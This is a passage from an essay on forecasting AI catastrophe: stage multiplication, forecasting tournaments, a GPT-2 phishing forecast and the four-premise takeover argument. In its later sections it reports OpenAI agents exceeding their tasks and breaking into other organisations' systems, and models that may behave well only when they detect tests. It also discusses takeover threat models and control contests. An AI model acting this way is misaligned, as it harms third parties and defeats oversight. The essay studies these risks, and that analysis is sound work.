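Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of multiplication. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he argues that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 per cent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74 per cent.

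Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. The most important is to estimate the probability of a late stage without really assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If Trump had won four stages that looked like coin tosses, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances in each of the next two should have been well above half. People also overlook routes to the outcome that skip a listed stage. Finally, they avoid extreme probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80 per cent for a single step can't give a ten-step route more than about 11 per cent, even if every step is practically certain.

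The first mistake could change the earlier example a great deal. Suppose an AI system that had got through three steps would have to be so capable that the chance of the fourth was 0.5, not 0.2. The route would then have a probability of 6.75 per cent, and the chance of at least one failure from ten independent routes would rise from 24 per cent to about 50 per cent.

Yudkowsky most harshly criticised an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of many steps to judge whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he saw no plausible alternative path to revival. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had set a threshold beforehand and would have signed up if his estimate had passed it.

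Kaufman admitted that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to adjust fully for it. He had also made the reverse of the mechanics' mistake, by giving too much probability to the catch-all, the entry for "everything else" in a list of causes. His first version had so many "other" entries that together they made up a 75 per cent chance of failure, which he later reduced.

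Kaufman defended the method more generally by pointing out that people often use it to estimate how many visitors will get through each stage towards a purchase. These estimates are imperfect, but in his view they are much better than a single guess. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, one of Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, likewise recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

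Kaufman has the better case about the method, and Yudkowsky is right about how people misuse it. The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, so the errors come from the numbers and the choice of steps. One case proves little about Silver, because events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. But while a website owner can check a purchase estimate against thousands of real visitors, no such record exists for a new kind of AI failure, so its probabilities are much less reliable.

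Conversely, someone who wants a disaster to look likely can list 30 routes to it and ask for a probability for each. Many people would hesitate to go below 5 per cent, and 30 independent routes at 5 per cent each give a 79 per cent chance that at least one occurs. A useful check is to repeat the estimate with the steps or routes grouped differently. If the answer changes from 10 to 60 per cent, the estimate largely depends on the grouping.

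### How well forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked specialists in fields such as AI and biology, and superforecasters with excellent records in earlier tournaments, to estimate the chances of human extinction and other disasters up to 2100. It also asked about events in the next few years so that it could check some answers early.

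Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance, and the experts about 9 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so that July. When the institute checked this question and three others about AI tests in 2025, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the experts about 25 per cent. Four questions are a small sample, and these were related, so anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would probably have got all four wrong.

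Forecasters have also expected too much of AI, as "AI 2027" did on the software test and specialists did in the 2025 laboratory trial, where novices using chatbots did much worse than predicted. Someone who underestimates test scores can evidently still expect too much in the physical world. Forecasters should therefore estimate what a model can do separately from what people will achieve with it.

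People also tend to be too sure of their answers. Slovic and colleagues reported that when people put the odds of being right at 100 to 1, they were right only 73 per cent of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of including the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. A range of probabilities therefore reflects the uncertainty about an imagined failure better than a single figure does, and it should probably be wider than feels natural.

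### A procedure, tried on GPT-2

These results suggest a way to turn a worry into a forecast that people can check:

1. State the harm, and say who would have to confirm it.
2. List the steps it needs, and look for ways around each one.
3. Set a date.
4. Set a minimum size.
5. Estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, by imagining 100 such cases. Name an early sign that would show the step is happening.
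6. Add a catch-all with its own probability.
7. Score the forecast when the date arrives.

One of OpenAI's fears in 2019 was that people would use GPT-2 to automate phishing. A checkable version might be "By the end of 2020, criminals will send at least a million phishing emails written by GPT-2 in a single campaign, and a security company or police force will confirm it." The probabilities below are only illustrations:

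| Step | Probability | Early sign | What people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get the full model | 0.95 | A public copy | OpenAI released it in November 2019 |
| It writes usable emails with little sorting by hand | 0.4 | Working code on criminal forums | Discussion, but no code that OpenAI could find by November 2019 |
| Criminals find it cheaper than old templates or hired writers | 0.2 | People selling it as a service | No known case |
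| One campaign sends a million emails | 0.5 | Smaller campaigns | No known case |
| Investigators identify the model | 0.5 | A detector with few false alarms | A detector that would flag many innocent emails |

The first four steps give a 3.8 per cent chance of the harm, and adding the fifth gives a 1.9 per cent chance that the harm happens and someone confirms it.

The early signs let the forecaster revise the estimate before the date arrives. Once the full model was public, the chance of the harm rose only to 4 per cent. Working code on criminal forums would have raised it to about 10 per cent, and a thriving trade in the service would have raised it to about 50 per cent. The same table would have been useful for later models, because better writing and easier tools changed the second and third steps.

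The catch-all is the hardest entry to estimate. One rough method is to count how many of the harms that later occurred were missing from earlier lists for similar technology. If four out of ten were missing, the forecaster could expect two unlisted harms for every three listed ones. In the example of ten independent routes, the expected number of listed failures is 0.27, so the catch-all would add 0.18. The chance of at least one failure of any kind would rise from 24 to about 36 per cent. This assumes that past lists were about as complete as the new one and that the harms are of similar size.

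For GPT-2, the catch-all might have covered any unlisted use of text generators that became a bigger nuisance than phishing by the end of 2024. Judges would need to agree beforehand on how to measure nuisance. Junk text written for advertising money would be a strong candidate, and a forecaster without a catch-all would have given it a probability of zero.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. No confirmed campaign of a million GPT-2 emails is known, so the outcome here counts as 0. A forecast of 1.9 per cent would score 0.0004, and one of 60 per cent would score 0.36. The low score is not evidence of skill, because the probabilities were chosen with hindsight. Even a real forecaster would need dozens of scored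 predictions to show skill rather than luck.

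## Whether the misses weaken arguments that name no route

Some people think that most of the danger from AI comes from harms that nobody has listed. Their argument doesn't depend on phishing, deepfakes or any other particular route, so failed predictions about those routes don't obviously count against it. Critics answer that both kinds of warning came from the same people, or at least from the same habits of thought.

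### The argument in four premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case of this kind in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is easier to assess as a list of premises, each with a label for what it concerns:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are far better than people at planning, research and persuasion (capability).
2. At least one of these systems will pursue aims that conflict with human survival or control (conflicting aims).
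3. Such a system will have many ways to get what it wants, including some that nobody has thought of, so blocking the known ones will not stop it (number of routes).
4. People will not get a chance to correct the mistake afterwards (no second try).

If all four are true, disaster is likely even though nobody can say by which steps it will come.

Supporters often explain the routes premise with chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can expect to lose without foreseeing any of the grandmaster's moves. Chess ratings give the weaker player's expected score per game as 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the rating gap, a win counts as 1 and a draw counts as a half. A club player rated 1,500 can expect about three points in a thousand games against a grandmaster rated 2,500.

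So the argument's supporters don't need to name the winning move. But the comparison with chess takes the argument's other premises for granted. The rules of chess give the two players opposite goals, while it is disputed whether an AI's goals would conflict with ours. Chess ratings are based on past games, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a much more capable machine. Chess players also start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who gives up a queen at the start may well lose to a good club player, and at the start of any conflict with an AI, people would control the power stations, the factories and the AI's own computers. Nobody knows how much more capable an AI would have to be to overcome such a handicap, and we can't work it out from chess.

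### The people behind the predictions

One reason to trust the argument less is that its most prominent supporter, Yudkowsky, has been wrong before. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected some of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. Yudkowsky had recently begun saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were accepting this estimate on trust.

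In 1999, at about the age of 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, "no later than 2010", and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power creating "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then improve its own code and soon transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and both have been central to progress since. But he also praised Cyc, an older AI project that Garfinkel considers a dead end.

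Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has spent a long time on the subject. He admitted that he had picked out bad predictions, and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He also accepted that it might be unfair to hold an essay Yudkowsky wrote at 20 against him, but thought it was relevant because Yudkowsky's early and later beliefs were both confident forecasts that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel still took the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

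A commenter replied that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", since most people with spotless records have never made a big claim. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but wanted to correct for that and still listen to him. In the commenter's example, Yudkowsky gives the main claims behind his research a 90 per cent chance of being right, while the commenter gives them 10 per cent. The commenter would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45 per cent, then average it with their own, weighting the halved figure at 30 per cent and their own at 70 per cent. The result is 20.5 per cent, about twice the commenter's original estimate.

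Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually original without being unusually good at judging probabilities. Yudkowsky's originality is therefore a reason to read his argument, but not to adopt his probability estimate. That estimate can matter a great deal. Another commenter pointed out that if AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, work to prevent deadly pandemics loses almost all its long-term value, because it helps only in the one case in 10,000 where people survive AI. If the chance is below 50 per cent, that work keeps more than half its value.

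Garfinkel's examples are a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty. They are much weaker evidence against the four premises, which Garfinkel mostly left aside. Many researchers who never made those predictions are also worried.

### From "possible" to "soon"

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) describes a pattern in predictions of technological doom since the First World War. Thinkers first argue, usually correctly, that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then describe how it might happen within a decade or two, relying on less well-supported assumptions but stating their caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats, and after 20 or 30 years most people lose interest.

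In a 1932 parliamentary debate, for example, the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Bombers did destroy whole cities. But by Landau-Taylor's estimate, the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which soldiers fought with pikes and muskets.

In a 1999 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that civilisation would eventually end in either superintelligence or extinction. Within a few lines he added that "my best guess is that the issue will be settled now". The first claim has no deadline and doesn't support the guess that the outcome would come soon.

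Landau-Taylor also complains that careful forecasters speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong, and notes that Yudkowsky now refuses to give dates. An argument that names neither a route nor a date is even harder to refute, because its supporters can answer every miss by saying that the harm will come some other way, at some other time. If they would say this whatever happened, the argument would give no information about what to expect.

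The history of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it first appears. Landau-Taylor counts smog, polluted rivers and damage to the ozone layer among the dooms that failed to arrive, but these look like prevented harms, since he also describes how governments required cleaner industry and manufacturers replaced the harmful chemicals. Any reader would also find that every past prediction of human extinction had failed, because nobody would be left to record a success. Landau-Taylor concedes that the failure of the vivid scenarios may have little logical bearing on the abstract case behind them. His best point is that a sound argument that something could happen does not show it will happen within ten years.

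### The doctor and the drug

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends repeated warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024). He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug and a doctor who warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 milligrams and then 500, and the patient survives both. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander argues that a warning that a dose might be dangerous is not a failed prediction when the dose turns out to be safe.

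The more confident a warning was, the more a miss should reduce trust. Alexander compares two theories about Western arms for Ukraine, one in which each new type of weapon has a 2 per cent chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon and one in which there is no such risk. Someone who starts at even odds should still give the first theory a 48.5 per cent probability after three new types are delivered and Russia uses no nuclear weapon. That outcome had a 94 per cent chance under the first theory (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98) and a 100 per cent chance under the second.

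He contrasts this with a pundit who says before every election that one party will abolish democracy. Nothing makes that risk grow from one election to the next, so the pundit gets no credit for being early. If the pundit puts the chance at 90 per cent each time, and a listener initially thinks the pundit is as likely to be right as wrong, the listener should put the chance of dictatorship at about 45 per cent. After three normal elections, that should fall to 0.09 per cent.

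The drug example assumes that a lethal dose exists. This is a safe assumption for drugs, since even water is poisonous in large enough amounts. Alexander argues that AI must also become dangerous at some point, because it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists. AI can already hack important systems. But a system that can rob a company is very different from one that can end human control, just as a dose that makes one patient ill does not prove that some dose would kill everybody. Supporters of the unnamed-route argument have to use their premises to establish that AI could reach that greater level of danger, because the drug example does not show it.

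A calculation shows what we can learn from safe doses when nobody knows whether a lethal one exists. Suppose 100 milligrams of a drug is safe and a doctor considers doubling the dose up to eight times, to 25,600 milligrams. If a lethal dose lies in that range, it is equally likely to fall in any of the eight steps. The patient survives the first three doublings.

| | A lethal dose certainly lies in the range | Even odds that one does |
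|---|---|---|
| Chance that one exists, at first | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that one exists, after three safe doublings | 100% | 38% |
| Chance that the first doubling kills | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Chance that the fourth doubling kills | 20% | 7.7% |

In the right-hand column, the patient has good reason to doubt that the drug is deadly at all, even though the next dose is slightly more dangerous than the first was. Each safe dose makes it less likely that a lethal dose exists, but if one does, it must be among the fewer doses that remain. It can therefore be reasonable to worry less about AI overall while staying just as careful about the next model.

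### Coffee and other false alarms

Yann LeCun has compared fear of AI with old fears about coffee. A single false alarm shows only that false alarms happen. It is easy to find both warnings that failed and dangers that were neglected, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Estimating how often warnings fail would require a fair sample of them.

Some old warnings were also less wrong than people remember. Rulers disliked coffee houses because they expected revolutionaries to meet there, and revolutionaries did. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Many of these critics foresaw a real change but overestimated the damage, or failed to foresee benefits that later generations thought outweighed the harm.

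This defence is limited because a generous enough judge will find almost any warning partly right. A critic who predicted that coffee would make society collapse was still wrong about the collapse. The defence also doesn't help with extinction, since no later generation would be left to decide that the change had been worth it.

### An update from even odds

We can estimate roughly how much the misses should matter. Suppose a reader gives the argument that names no route a 50% chance of being sound. Even if it is sound, most predictions that name a route will fail, because each names only one. For illustration, say that a prediction fails with probability 0.8 if the argument is sound and 0.9 if it is not.

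Each miss then multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. Five independent misses multiply them by 0.55, which lowers the reader's confidence from 50 to about 36 per cent. If the five misses share one cause, such as a habit of overrating every new tool, they are closer to a single piece of evidence. Counting them as one miss lowers the reader's confidence only to 47 per cent.

A hit is stronger evidence than a miss because hits are rarer. With the same figures, a prediction comes true with probability 0.2 if the argument is sound and 0.1 if it is not, so one hit doubles the odds that the argument is sound. It takes almost six misses to cancel one hit.

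| Evidence | Confidence that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Five independent misses | 36% |
| Five misses with one shared cause | 47% |
| Five independent misses and one late hit | 53% |
| Five misses with one shared cause, and one late hit | 64% |

Five of the seven cases can fairly be counted as misses and one as a late hit, if GPT-2 is a miss, AI hacking is the hit, and biological weapons remain an open case.

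The result depends heavily on the starting figures. If a sound argument implied that half of all such predictions would come true, each miss would have a probability of only 0.5, and five independent misses would cut the reader's confidence to 5 per cent. Misses therefore weaken the argument more when its supporters point to a long list of imminent dangers than when they say that most listed dangers will come to nothing.

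Even the fall to 36 per cent probably gives the misses too much weight. Psychologists studied the crash dilemma, security researchers designed the road stickers, and machine learning researchers predicted model collapse. None of these predictions follows from the idea that a superhuman machine would defeat humanity, so they should fail about equally often whether or not that idea is right. A collection of forecasts that once looked wrong will also contain many misses in either case. The hit should count for less too, because the 2018 hacking forecast was about people misusing AI, not machines with aims of their own. If so, readers should change their original estimate only slightly. Yudkowsky's failed predictions are more relevant than most of the seven, because he also makes the argument.

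### Which premises the misses affect

The misses are most directly evidence about forecasters' judgement and about the step from capability to harm. Finding an audience and working in a laboratory turned out to be harder than getting text or advice from a model. Someone who assumed that a new ability leads quickly to disaster should now have less confidence in the routes premise, because a plan can fail for many reasons that are hard to foresee.

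But these obstacles stopped people using fairly weak tools, so they are little evidence of what would stop a system much better than any person at finding an audience or working out why an experiment failed. Two findings about imagined failures also support the routes premise. People give too little weight to causes missing from a list, and several unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk.

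The capability premise is slightly stronger. Model collapse was predicted to make AI worse, and the failure of that prediction removed one reason to expect progress to stall. The evidence on conflicting aims is mixed. Chatbots understand what people want better than the genie stories suggested, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their tasks and broke into other organisations' systems. People have had a second try after every failure so far, though in some cases they could respond only after weeks or months.

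Suppose someone gives the four premises probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. If this person lowers the routes premise from 0.7 to 0.5 because of the misses, the total falls to 18 per cent. If they then raise the capability premise from 0.9 to 0.99 because of rapid progress, the total rises to about 20 per cent. A long record of misses can thus lower the estimate noticeably without coming close to refuting the argument.

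### Safe because they are weak

Why no disaster has happened matters as much as the fact that none has. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend, which is called misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

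The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had reasoned similarly a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), whose argument also relied partly on the limited abilities of the model Claude Opus 4.

If a model is safe only because it is weak, a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence about its aims. Suppose a hostile model would have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The probability of a year without one is then 99.9 per cent if the model is hostile and 100 per cent if it is harmless. A reader who started out thinking these equally likely would, after such a year, put the chance that the model is hostile at 49.97 per cent.

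This affects any inference from old models to new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one of several reasons to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but it also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Alexander's patient also had plenty of experience with earlier doses, which did not show that a higher dose would be safe. Experience with weaker models is still useful evidence, especially if developers trained the new ones in much the same way, but it becomes weaker evidence with every large increase in ability.

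That increase may already be under way in AI research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by speeding up AI development, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This also complicates Garfinkel's verdict on the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a breakthrough from a small team with little computing power, but his idea that AI would help to improve AI no longer looks far-fetched.

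### What would count against the argument

An argument without a specified route can still be wrong in ways people could observe. People who expect a grandmaster to win cannot predict the moves, but they would have to reconsider if the grandmaster kept losing. Each of the four premises has a similar test.

The capability premise would look doubtful if AI systems stopped improving for several years despite heavy investment. This has not happened. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the skills that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Scores on a test might therefore level off only because the test had become too easy.

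If increasingly capable models broke fewer and fewer limits, even when they had no sign that anyone was checking, that would be evidence against conflicting aims. The last condition is hard to confirm, because Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would produce the same test results as a trustworthy one.

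Researchers could use unequal contests to study how many routes are open to an attacker. They could give a strong model a forbidden goal inside a simulated company, and have weaker models and people defend the company with the advantages that real defenders have, such as control of the computers and the power to shut things down. They would then repeat the contest with increasingly strong attackers. If the attackers' success rate rose from 60 to 90 to 99 per cent, the chess comparison would look apt. If it stayed near 60 per cent because the attackers lacked information or time that greater ability could not supply, the routes premise would look doubtful. A simulation can leave out routes that its designers did not think of, so a win for the defenders would be weaker evidence than a win for the attackers.

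The claim that there will be no second try would weaken if failures kept growing gradually and people noticed and fixed each one before the next. It would gain support if developers kept finding serious incidents only months after they happened, as OpenAI did in 2026.

Supporters can also make the argument as a whole testable by adding a condition and a deadline. Suppose they say that disaster has a 90 per cent chance of occurring within five years of the first AI systems that outperform the best people at nearly everything. Suppose also that, if the argument is unsound, those five years have a 95 per cent chance of passing without disaster. If they do pass without disaster, a reader who started with 50 per cent confidence in the argument should cut it to about 10 per cent. The five years start only when such systems exist, so earlier years without disaster hardly count against the argument,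 just as the early years of chatbots that could not yet help anyone make a weapon hardly count against forecasts that chatbots would do so.

If the argument were right, nobody would be able to learn from this test. Results from weaker systems are less conclusive, but they arrive while people can still act on them. Both sides could therefore write down now which of those results would change their estimates, and by how much.
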